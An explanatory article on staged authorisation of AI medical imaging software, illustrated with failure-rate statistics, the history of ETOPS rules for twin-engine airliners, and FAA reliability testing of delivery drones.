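# Widening an AI system's permitted use in stages, on evidence of stable performance

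## What it means to widen an AI system's permitted use in stages

Staged authorisation is a way of regulating AI systems whose mistakes can injure people. A regulator permits a system in a small area of use, measures how often it fails there, and permits wider use only if the record meets conditions that the regulator set in advance. The approach is older than modern AI. Aviation regulators let twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports as their engines failed less often. Versions of it now exist for insulin pumps, prescribing software and driverless taxis.

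This kind of permission covers a particular use of an AI system as well as the system itself. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a scoring scheme for such permissions, argues that the usual documents about an AI system, such as developers' summary sheets and voluntary audits, describe the system but do not settle whether it may operate in a given place, for a given purpose, under given conditions. These details make up the system's operating scope, which sets out what it may do, for whom, where, on which tasks, in what numbers and with how much human review. A stage is a period in which the system runs under one fixed operating scope. A gate is the set of conditions the system must meet before the next stage begins. If performance worsens, the regulator can order a step back to a narrower scope.

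### An invented example

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "needs a radiologist". The most serious failure is a dangerous miss, in which the AI labels an X-ray "normal" when it shows serious disease.

In the first stage, a radiologist checks every reading before anyone acts on it, so a miss does no harm as long as the radiologist catches it. After 3,000 readings, the regulator reviews the number of misses. If it is low enough, the second stage begins, in which the radiologist checks a random tenth of the readings and the other "normal" results go straight to the patient's doctor. In the third stage, nobody checks a "normal" result before it goes out. In the fourth stage, five more hospitals join.

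British law would stop this plan at the end of its first stage, because a human operator must be the final signatory of every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). Other parts of Europe have gone further. On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must still read each of the remaining mammograms, according to MedTech Dive.

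### How operating scope grows, and what each kind of growth risks

Widening an AI system's use can mean using it on a different group of people. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, pooled eleven studies of AI that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The AI flagged 99.9% of abnormal images in general populations and 96.2% in hospital patients, so it missed 1 in 1,000 abnormal images in the first group and 38 in 1,000 in the second. The size of this gap is unreliable because the studies tested different systems, and the three general-population studies alone ranged from 66.7% to 99.9%. Still, a hospital that moves its AI from routine health checks to the wards has no grounds for assuming that it will flag the same share of abnormal images.

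Children are the clearest case. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, describes a hypothetical emergency department that uses AI to move urgent brain scans up the reading list. A child with a brain haemorrhage waits several hours because the tool was not meant for children and the radiographer, who had noticed the bleed, assumed the AI would flag it. The guidance also cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about an AI tool that failed to detect a haemorrhage in a child.

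A new hospital brings new equipment and habits even if its patients are much the same. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, note that sites can differ in their mix of diseases, use of portable or fixed machines, detectors, image processing and local reporting practice. Even small differences can affect an AI system's output. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case in which a routine software upgrade to a mammography machine tripled the rate at which an AI tool flagged women for recall, to nearly half of all studies. The AI itself had not changed, and the rate returned to normal after staff recalibrated its threshold.

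Regulators have to consider new tasks separately, because an AI's skill at detecting one finding is weak evidence of its skill at detecting another. Basar and colleagues ran one product on X-rays from 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. It caught 91% of the visible fractures (a rough figure, since there were only 32) and 64% of the visible cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A task can also widen without any change to the software. Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. If a hospital starts to count old scars and stable post-operative changes as normal, the AI clears more patients and has to make harder judgements.

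Increasing the volume of readings need not raise the failure rate, but it multiplies the harm from a given rate. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore polyclinic that takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. At a hypothetical rate of 1 dangerous miss per 1,000 readings, the clinic would have four or five a year. At 250,000 readings a month, roughly the scale on which Vara's software already supports radiologists in Germany, the same rate would mean 250 misses a month. A fault in shared software can also affect every site on the same day, unlike a tired radiologist's errors.

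Removing human review takes away both a safeguard and a source of evidence, because the radiologist who would have caught a miss would also have counted it. Nash and colleagues note that once radiologists leave the process, the usual audits of disagreements between readers are no longer possible, and that reports of harm are a poor substitute because people report so few problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists go on re-reading a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. The third stage of the invented plan, in which no one checks a result before it goes out, therefore needs random checks afterwards. Without them, the regulator would have almost no evidence on which to base the fourth stage.

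Widening one dimension at a time makes it easier to trace a problem to the change that caused it. If the hospital stops reviewing the system's results and starts using the system for children in the same month, and misses then rise, nobody can tell which change to reverse.

### What opens a gate, and who holds it

A performance gate opens when the measured failure rate is low enough. A time gate opens after a set period, such as six months, and a volume gate after a set number of cases, regardless of the results. Time and volume requirements are useful because six months of operation will include some winter chest infections, and no one can measure a low failure rate without many cases. But a system that missed twenty cancers would pass either sort of gate. Elapsed time is also only a rough guide to how much evidence has been collected. At the Singapore polyclinic's pace, 3,000 readings would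 take between seven and ten months, so a six-month gate would open too soon.

The same caution applies to figures that companies offer as a track record. According to *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*, Oxipit's ChestLink processed more than 500,000 chest X-rays under supervision, over more than a year, before its certification. That is a large number, but whether ChestLink would pass a performance gate depends on how many misses the supervisors found.

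ChestLink also shows how a company's own gradual release differs from staged authorisation. Oxipit's *AI autonomy in medical imaging*, written before the certification, sets out three steps for each hospital. First, the software reads past X-rays for three weeks to three months, and the company compares its results with the original reports. It then runs in the background while the radiologist works, and company and hospital staff review the cases where the two disagree. Finally, it independently reports the X-rays it rates as clearly normal, and the audits continue. A regulator might well copy these steps, but here the company and its customer decide together when to move on, and both gain when the software takes over more work.

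In a one-off approval, an outside body examines the evidence once and then admits the product to the market for a stated use. Vara's certificate is of this kind, though what came before and after it looks staged. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that the software had worked in Germany's screening programme since 2019 with a radiologist responsible for every mammogram. The certificate then made the autonomous feature available to screening programmes across Europe, subject to each country's guidelines. Vara also built a working way to step back, a monitor that returns a site to full human reading when cancer detection, recall rates or other signals leave set limits. But the arrangement has no further regulatory check as autonomous use spreads from the first site to many.

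### The arithmetic of rare failures

A performance gate needs a number, in this case the failure rate, which is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use over which the failures were counted. It may be measured in readings, as here, or in flight hours, miles or patient-days. Three dangerous misses in 3,000 readings is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

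Zero misses in 3,000 readings doesn't mean that the AI will never miss anything. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made this point to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. It is more useful to estimate how high the true failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no misses.

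If misses occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number of misses over the whole exposure (the true rate multiplied by the exposure). This chance falls to 5% when *m* is almost exactly 3. A true rate of 3 divided by the exposure would therefore produce a clean record only one time in twenty, and any higher rate would produce one less often. That rate is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Doctors call this calculation the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues credit it to the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommend it for samples of more than 30.

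If the AI makes 3,000 readings with no dangerous miss, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous misses is 3 ÷ 3,000, or about 1 in 1,000. The record doesn't show that the rate is any lower than that.

If misses have occurred, the same reasoning gives larger numerators. With one miss, *m* must satisfy e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05, and with two, e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, tabulates the solutions.

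| Dangerous misses | Divide this by exposure | Upper bound after 3,000 readings | Readings needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | about 1 in 630 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | about 1 in 480 | 6,300 |

Some tables, such as McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, give 3.69, 5.57 and 7.22 instead. Those are two-sided limits, which split the 5% between rates that are too high and rates that are too low. A safety gate tests only whether the rate is too high.

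The bound depends on which readings count toward the exposure. The AI can miss disease only in patients who have it, and Vasilev and colleagues cite studies in which between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays were abnormal. If 10% of the 3,000 were abnormal, only 300 readings tested whether the AI would miss disease, and the upper bound on its misses among sick patients is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 in 100. The same clean record therefore gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 for all readings and 1 in 100 for sick patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies within age and sex groups too, so if only 150 of the readings were of women over eighty, the bound for them is 1 in 50. In the second stage of the example, where the radiologist checks a tenth of the readings, only that tenth counts toward the exposure.

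The calculation also assumes that cases are independent and that conditions stay the same, and hospitals can break both assumptions. If the AI misreads images from one portable machine, its misses will cluster, and 3,000 readings taken mostly on other machines will look better than they should. Software updates can change conditions. The Royal College of Radiologists reports on a lung-scan tool whose old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of the scans that an audit compared; in about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change their follow-up. The old version's record is therefore weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Opening a gate also deliberately changes conditions, because the upper bound describes the stage that has just ended, under the old scope. That is a good reason to begin with full checking again at each new hospital.

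Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. If radiologists spot only half of the AI's misses, 3,000 clean readings count as only 1,500 and support a bound of 1 in 500. A tumour that both the AI and the radiologist overlook may be found a year later or never. More advanced statistical methods can allow for clustering and changing conditions, but they cannot recover a miss that nobody recorded.

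### Two ways for a gate to go wrong

A gate can pass an unsafe system or hold back a safe one. Suppose the regulator has decided that 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 readings is too many, and requires 3,000 readings without one. A system with exactly that miss rate will pass about 5% of the time by luck. A system ten times safer, with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, will fail about 26% of the time because of at least one miss.

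Loosening the rule to allow one miss in 3,000 readings would make both the safe and the unsafe system more likely to pass, whereas requiring more readings helps only the safe one. If the regulator instead allows up to two misses in 6,300 readings, the unsafe system still passes about 5% of the time, but the safer one now fails less than 3% of the time. At the Singapore polyclinic's pace, this means a delay of 14 to 21 months. It also matters that the regulator fixes the number of readings beforehand, because a company that may start a fresh run of 3,000 after each failed attempt has about a 40% chance of getting the unsafe system through within ten tries.

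How strict the standard should be depends partly on the failure rate of the people or older systems that the AI would replace. Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous tool should do no worse than the professional standard for people who report chest X-rays. If a hospital's radiologists miss 1 in 500, a regulator who requires proof that the AI misses no more than 1 in 5,000 keeps patients with the less accurate reader until that proof is complete.

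Holding back a safe system causes harm that is hard to see, such as queues and late diagnoses. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report. TechRepublic reports that in a Vara-funded study of 461,818 German women, screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for the standard two radiologists. Radiologists still took part in the AI-supported readings, so the result is not evidence for removing them. But if the AI caused the difference, withholding it would have left about one more cancer undetected for every 1,000 women screened.

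## Twin-engine airliners: longer routes for lower engine failure rates

Since 1985, aviation regulators have let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport as their engines have failed less often. The arrangement, called ETOPS (originally short for "extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes"), ties wider permission directly to a measured failure rate.

A twin-engine aircraft that loses an engine over the ocean has to reach an airport on the remaining one. The longer this diversion takes, the more likely that engine is to fail too. The operating scope is therefore a limit on how many minutes the aircraft may be from a suitable airport, flying on one engine, at any point on its route.

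### From 60 minutes to more than 180

According to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of ETOPS (DeSantis, 2013), piston engines failed about once every 4,000 flight hours in 1952. At that rate, a fleet of 200 aircraft would have, on average, one double engine failure every sixteen years. In 1953 the United States barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from an airport. Jet engines proved much more reliable, and regulators freed three-engine jets from the limit in 1964.

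By the early 1980s Boeing and Airbus were building twin-engine airliners with the range to cross the Atlantic. When Boeing asked for a longer limit, Lynn Helms, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before that happened. Helms worried less about the engines than about whether one engine could power everything else on board, including the de-icing system. Boeing offered fire suppression in the cargo hold and extra sources of electricity, and Helms reportedly softened before leaving office in 1984. The limit then rose in steps, which the FAA (2007) recounts in the preamble to its ETOPS rule.

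| Year | Limit for twins (minutes from an airport) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 | All routes |
| 1977 | 75 | The Caribbean, by exception |
| 1985 | 120 | Approved aircraft and airlines |
| 1988 | 180 | Approved aircraft and airlines |
| 2000 | 207 | North Pacific, when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute plan |
| 2007 | More than 180 | Mostly named regions |

The early results were mixed. According to DeSantis, airlines made 13,000 ETOPS flights between May 1985 and December 1986 and reported 25 incidents, six of them more than an hour from an airport. An FAA official admitted being surprised by how often engine trouble occurred in the first six months. In three cases, maintenance problems caused a loss of oil, and the crews had to shut down an engine.

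In 1987, manufacturers were pressing for 180-minute approval, but an FAA manager wanted a longer record first because no combination of aircraft and engine had reached a million engine-hours. American Airlines was the first airline to receive the approval, in 1989. Its Boeing 767-200s averaged 0.019 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, just under the limit of 0.02.

For diversion times beyond 180 minutes, the FAA also considers whether an airline needs the extra time. Its 2008 guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)*, explains that most of these permissions cover a specific region because longer diversions can add risk. Airlines should plan to stay within 180 minutes wherever they can, however reliable their engines are.

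### What the aircraft and the airline must show

The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately. For the aircraft, it assesses a particular model with a particular engine. The rule text, FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, offers manufacturers a route based on service experience. All the aircraft of that kind in the world must together have run their engines for at least 250,000 hours, although the FAA may accept fewer if there is other relevant experience. Over the latest twelve months, the engines must have shut down in flight no more than:

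- 0.05 times per 1,000 engine-hours, for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport
- 0.02 times, for routes up to 180 minutes
- 0.01 times, for longer routes

The FAA can make exceptions to these limits. A twin-engine aircraft logs two engine-hours for each hour it flies, so a shutdown rate of 0.01 means one shutdown in about 50,000 flight hours. The FAA recalculates the rate monthly, dropping the oldest month and adding the newest. If an aircraft seeking 120-minute approval has a rate between 0.02 and 0.05, its manufacturer must list changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

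The engine-hours can come from any flight, including short ones that stay near an airport. The regulator can therefore use evidence from flights where a shutdown poses little danger to judge routes where it would be an emergency. This works because distance from an airport affects how dangerous a shutdown is much more than how often one happens. The X-ray software in the previous section lacks this advantage, because moving it from routine health checks to hospital wards may change the miss rate itself.

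Because so much depends on the shutdown count, airlines and manufacturers have argued over what belongs in it. The FAA counts a shutdown only if the aircraft is off the ground. It includes a pilot briefly switching an engine off and on again, even if the engine runs normally for the rest of the flight. It excludes an engine that goes out and relights automatically, and one that keeps running but gives too little thrust.

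That last exclusion leaves a gap, because a crew that sees an oil warning can reduce the engine to idle without shutting it down. Crews can have good reason to do this, since an idling engine still helps with cabin pressure, de-icing and electricity. But Defense Daily warned that it keeps a shutdown out of the statistics and may raise the chance that the engine breaks apart, and suggested tracking a second rate that includes idled engines. In *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010), the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, leaves these cases out of the rate but partly closes the gap by asking manufacturers to list every occasion on which a crew reduced thrust below the normal level.

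The FAA rule requires more than a low failure rate. The manufacturer must list every shutdown and every loss of thrust control, with the weather, the phase of flight and the cause. It must also show an effective fix for each cause, and those fixes become conditions of the approval. The rule waives a fix if nobody can find the cause, if no fix is technically feasible, or if the fleet's rate is already at or below 0.02 (0.01 for routes beyond 180 minutes). Finally, the manufacturer must test-fly a diversion on one engine with other serious failures.

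An airline needs its own approval to fly these routes, even with an aircraft already approved for them. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline needed twelve months of experience with the same aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes, and twelve more on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones. The FAA also reviewed the airline's maintenance, crew training and flight planning. The oil losses of the first six months show why the airline's approval matters, because a reliable engine can still fail if a mechanic leaves a part loose.

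### What happens when the rate rises

After approval, the manufacturers and the FAA continue to monitor the world fleet. If the fleet's engine failure rate goes above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. The FAA can also order repairs or withdraw the approval.

The FAA will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate, since a small fleet can exceed the limit by bad luck. Ten twins that each fly ten hours a day build up 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit, for twelve months. A fleet of a hundred flying the same daily hours could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit. The FAA therefore asks the airline to investigate each shutdown and correct the cause. If the FAA finds that a series of shutdowns has a common cause, or reflects a wider fault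 in the airline's programme, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline fixes the problem.

EASA takes a similar view. It does not always act when the shutdown rate exceeds its target, and it can act on a single worrying shutdown even when the rate is within the target. This approach is fairer to small airlines than an automatic cut-off. But because no shutdown rate automatically requires a return to shorter routes, passengers depend on the regulator's willingness to act against an airline or manufacturer that disagrees.

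EASA also has a working definition of stability. It stops holding regular reviews once it considers a family of aircraft "mature". To qualify, the family must have flown at least 250,000 hours, operated in a wide range of conditions such as cold, heat, altitude and humidity, and stayed at or below its target for at least two years.

The FAA once thought 0.02 was the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. Meanwhile, ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA attributes the lower rates to better designs and companies' efforts to keep their fleets below the limits.

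DeSantis describes some evidence that the ETOPS requirements helped reduce engine shutdowns. United Airlines applied ETOPS maintenance practices to its four-engine 747s, which were exempt from the rules, and reported far fewer shutdowns. Still, engines might have improved without the requirements, and airlines had their own reasons to want fewer shutdowns. People at a 1991 industry seminar put the average cost of one at $850,000.

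### How much 250,000 hours can prove

The FAA compares the observed shutdown rate with its limits and adds no margin for chance. Two shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours give a rate of 0.008 per 1,000 engine-hours, which meets the strictest limit. But the upper bound, calculated as for the X-rays, is 6.30 ÷ 250,000, or about 0.025 per 1,000, which exceeds that limit. An observed rate can also meet the other limits while its upper bound exceeds them.

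| Routes | Highest permitted rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Most shutdowns allowed in 250,000 hours | Upper bound with that many shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 | 0.078 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 0.042 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2 | 0.025 |

A fleet with no engine shutdowns in the minimum 250,000 hours would still have a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.012 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, so the minimum is too short to establish a rate of 0.01. A fleet with two shutdowns would need 630,000 hours. The rate may also be based on fewer than 250,000 hours, because it covers only the latest twelve months and a new fleet may have taken longer than that to reach the minimum.

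A large fleet soon collects much more data. A hundred twins each flying ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours in a year, so later monitoring can settle questions that the original record left open. Until then, the approval rests partly on the analysis of the causes of engine failures and the fixes for them.

A good engine can also have a high shutdown rate when its fleet has flown few hours. Four months after the Airbus A320 entered service, one of its engine types had a rate of 0.14 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the limit for 180 minutes. The rate did not fall below 0.02 until the sixteenth month, though DeSantis reports only two shutdowns in the first two years. If one shutdown produced the rate of 0.14, the fleet had run for only about 7,000 engine-hours. An engine that exactly met the 0.02 limit would have a 13% chance of at least one shutdown in that time.

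### The chance of losing both engines

EASA derives its target rates from a model of how likely an aircraft is to lose both engines for unrelated reasons. It starts from the record of jet aircraft, about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes. It allows a hundredth of that, or 3 per billion hours, for a double engine failure. For routes beyond 180 minutes it allows only 1 per billion.

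The model multiplies the chance that one of the engines fails in cruise by the chance that the other fails during the diversion. Dividing by the length of the flight then gives the risk per hour:

*p* = [2 × *C* × (*T* − *t*)] × [*M* × *t*] ÷ *T*

Here *T* is the length of the planned flight in hours and *t* is the length of the diversion. *C* is the hourly shutdown rate in cruise, and *M* is the rate for an engine running harder because the other has shut down. Using manufacturers' data, EASA sets *C* at half the overall shutdown rate and *M* at twice the overall rate.

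EASA's worked example is a 20-hour flight that loses an engine halfway and needs ten more hours to land. With an overall engine failure rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, *C* is 0.000005 and *M* is 0.00002. The chance of losing either engine in the first ten hours is 2 × 0.000005 × 10, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of the remaining engine failing in the next ten hours is 0.00002 × 10, or 2 in 10,000. Multiplying these gives a 2 in 100 million chance of losing both engines during the flight. Dividing by 20 gives 1 per billion hours, which equals the target.

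If *r* is the overall shutdown rate, the formula simplifies to 2*r*²*t*(*T* − *t*) ÷ *T*. Because the rate is squared, halving it cuts the risk to a quarter, and much longer diversions require only moderately better engines. On the same 20-hour flight, a three-hour diversion meets the target at a shutdown rate of about 0.014, and a ten-hour diversion meets it at 0.010.

The FAA set the same engine failure rate limit, 0.01, for all routes beyond 180 minutes so that it would not have to reassess the engines at each extension. Whichever other system on the aircraft would run out first, such as fire suppression in the cargo hold, then limits the diversion time.

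Defense Daily published a simpler calculation by Pierre Sprey, whom it describes as a statistical expert. Sprey assumed a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion. On an eight-hour flight, the two engines run for a combined 16 hours, so the chance that one shuts down is 3.2 in 10,000. The chance that the other then fails within three hours is 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives a 1.92 in 100 million chance that both engines fail.

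Defense Daily gives the result per hour of engine operation, but the calculation gives the chance per flight. Dividing by the flight's eight hours gives 2.4 per billion flight hours, which is within EASA's allowance of 3. At 1,000 such flights a day, unrelated failures would stop both engines about once in 140 years.

### When one cause stops both engines

These calculations assume that the two engines fail independently, but the engines share a fuel supply, mechanics and pilots. Defense Daily's main objection is that even a few shared causes of failure would make the calculated risk far too low.

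Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. On Sprey's eight-hour flight, this adds 3.2 in 10 million to the chance of a double failure, which makes the total about 18 times as high. At 1,000 flights a day, an aircraft would lose both engines about every eight years. (Defense Daily prints a 1,668-fold increase, but that would require one shutdown in ten to have a shared cause.)

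If one shutdown in about 17,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, Sprey's figure would double. No airline could rule that out by counting shutdowns. By the rule of three, doing so would take about 50,000 shutdowns without a double failure, or five billion engine-hours at a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

A single cause has stopped both engines of an airliner several times. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion error, and both engines stopped in flight. A month later, the crew of a United Airlines 767 shut down both engines when they overheated, then restarted them. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped, and it glided to the Azores. All three aircraft landed safely, though the FAA called the two that ran out of fuel "extremely lucky". The National Research Council's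 *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) describes another possibility, in which one engine fails and the crew shuts down the good one.

Some critics concluded that long ocean flights needed more than two engines. *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) cites the safety analyst Robert Besco, who argued that the failure of a single system should never force an aircraft to operate under emergency conditions. No shutdown rate would satisfy this principle. But extra engines protect mainly against unrelated failures. As Boeing's Dick Taylor pointed out after the Air Canada incident, an aircraft that runs out of fuel loses all its engines, however many it has.

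The regulators reply that engine reliability was always only part of the test. The FAA summarises its approach as "preclude and protect", which means preventing diversions and making sure passengers survive any that still happen. An ETOPS aircraft needs three independent sources of electrical power. Its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines must also carry enough fuel to fly at low altitude to an airport if the cabin loses pressure, and check the weather at the airports where they might divert.

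In March 2003 a bearing failed in one engine of a United Airlines 777 on its way from Auckland to Los Angeles. The aircraft flew for 177 minutes on the other engine, against headwinds, and landed safely in Hawaii.

This protects well against the loss of one engine but less well against the loss of both, because most of the protection assumes that one engine is still running. For causes that could stop both engines, the FAA relies on more specific measures. Newer two-pilot aircraft must have an alarm that sounds while there is still enough fuel to divert. The FAA also limits "dual maintenance", work on the same system of both engines during one visit, to make it less likely that a mechanic repeats a mistake on the second engine. Such measures work against causes that engineers already know about.

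Other dangers have nothing to do with the engines. Aviation Today's *Safety ETOPS Revisited* (2003) pointed out that a fire can destroy an aircraft within tens of minutes, long before the end of a three-hour diversion. It also noted that the electronics bays of some aircraft had no smoke detectors or fire suppression. When commenters asked for smoke detection standards, the FAA replied that smoke in the cockpit was beyond the scope of its 2007 rule.

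Defense Daily cites an estimate that only one diversion in four results from an engine problem. As engines improved, the engine shutdown rate therefore became a less complete measure of how safe long twin-engine flights were. A regulator that extends permission based on a single failure rate has to keep checking whether that failure is still the main danger.

### Testing in place of service

The required service experience takes time to accumulate. In July 1984, about two years after the 767 entered service, the version with Pratt & Whitney engines had reached 276,920 engine-hours, but the General Electric version had only 191,400. Airlines then needed a year of their own experience before they could fly 120-minute routes, and a second year before they could fly 180-minute routes.

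This delay threatened sales of Boeing's next long-range twin, the 777. The aircraft could fly 7,500 nautical miles, but airlines would have had to wait two years to use it fully. Rival aircraft with three or four engines could cross the Pacific on the day of delivery. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service, an arrangement known as early ETOPS.

The FAA agreed in 1994, on strict conditions that DeSantis describes. Older rules required only that an engine shutdown not endanger the flight, but Boeing now had to design the aircraft so that failures would not lead to a shutdown. It had to review the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft and prove by testing that the 777 would not repeat them. Failures during the test programme could be no more frequent than on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. Boeing also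 had to track every relevant problem and build a proven remedy into the design before the FAA would give its approval.

The engine went through 3,000 simulated flights, because Boeing had found that 97% of propulsion problems appear within that many flights. In EASA's later version of this test, engineers unbalance the engine's rotating parts to make it vibrate, run it at high power for three simulated diversions, and then take it apart to look for damage. The 777 also made eight real diversions of 180 minutes on one engine.

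These tests covered too few hours to establish the shutdown rate by counting shutdowns. The 777 flew for about 3,000 hours in testing, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.5 per 1,000 hours, 25 times the limit. The approval depended on the engineers' knowledge of how jet engines fail and on evidence that they had dealt with each known cause.

Many people doubted that this was enough. Richard Livingston, who chaired an airline passengers' association, said that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life". Two engine makers had already sought early approval for engines that then fell short of expectations. But the A320's engines had proved reliable from the start, once the FAA discounted their misleading early failure rate, and this helped persuade the agency that a new aircraft could be ready for long routes on delivery.

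The FAA approved the 777 in May 1995. The process added nine months to certification and took 120,000 hours of FAA staff time, about three times as much as any other aircraft had required. Early approval saved airlines two years of waiting, but it required much more work beforehand from the manufacturer and the regulator.

Some stages remained when the 777 entered service. United Airlines kept its 777s within 120 minutes of a diversion airport for the first few months to reassure its pilots. European regulators approved only 120 minutes at launch. They required 20,000 hours in service before allowing 180 minutes with Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines, and 50,000 hours with General Electric's engine, which was a new design.

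The FAA's 2007 rule includes the early route and adds a middle one, in which 15,000 engine-hours of service replace the long programme of demonstration flights. For engines approved without service experience, EASA requires special reporting until the fleet has accumulated at least 100,000 engine-hours and shown a stable shutdown rate.

Boeing could seek early approval because engineers had decades of records on why jet engines shut down and could test the new engine for each cause. The developer of an AI system that fails in unfamiliar ways would have far fewer known causes to test for, so its regulator would have to rely more on experience in service.

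## Drones and learning software in aviation

When companies began to build delivery drones, regulators did not have decades of failure records like those that supported early approval of the Boeing 777. The FAA instead had manufacturers fly each new model for a set number of hours without a serious failure. American and European regulators assess machine-learned software on larger aircraft, where one failure could kill hundreds of people, mainly by checking how developers design, train and test it.

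### Failure-free hours for delivery drones

In September 2022 the Matternet M2, a small delivery drone, became the first non-military drone to receive an FAA type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. The evaluation took four years, according to Matternet (2022). The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* lists the M2 among ten drones for which the agency proposed criteria in November 2020. The agency calls its evaluation method durability and reliability testing.

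The FAA writes separate criteria for each model under this common process. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for another of the ten, Amazon's 89-pound MK27-2, explains which failures count against a drone:

- Loss of flight, when the drone cannot complete its flight and landing as planned. Collisions and severe drops in height count.
- Loss of control, such as a spin.
- Loss of containment, when it leaves the area it should stay in.
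- An emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone.

A parachute landing outside the recovery zone counts as a failure even if it hurts nobody. A lost radio link does not count as loss of control if the drone safely follows its programmed plan.

A manufacturer must complete every test flight without any of these failures. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA replied that none would be. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the count of flight hours automatically after one failure if the manufacturer found the cause and proved a fix. The FAA answered that it wanted the flight hours completed successfully and did not intend to make such analysis part of the process. The FAA is less strict with twin-engine airliners, whose engines may shut down at a limited rate while manufacturers fix the causes.

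The flights must cover the conditions in which the manufacturer wants the drone to operate, including wind and darkness. Pilots of average skill must fly it, each supervising as many drones as the design allows (twenty for Amazon's). In separate tests, the manufacturer disables parts such as a motor, the radio link or satellite navigation, and shows that the drone stays under control and within its area.

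The published criteria do not give the number of hours. The FAA and each manufacturer agree on a method of compliance, based on where and how the drone will fly. One commenter called the link between hours and surroundings one of the most fundamental requirements, and asked for details so that every applicant would be treated equally. The FAA said only that a drone would need fewer hours for rural farm work than for city deliveries. Without the number, outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

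### Why more people below should mean more hours

The requirement could rise with population density. As an invented example, suppose a falling drone hits anyone within an area of 10 square metres, everyone is outdoors, and the regulator accepts at most one person struck per 100,000 flight hours.

Over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, one crash in 5,000 hits someone. The drone could therefore crash once every 20 hours and still meet the limit. By the rule of three, 60 failure-free hours would be enough to show this. Over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, one crash in 50 hits someone, so the drone may crash only once in 2,000 hours. Showing that takes 6,000 failure-free hours. A hundred times as many people below means a hundred times as many hours. (A real regulator would want more than 60 hours even over farmland, because drones can also damage property and hit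 other aircraft.)

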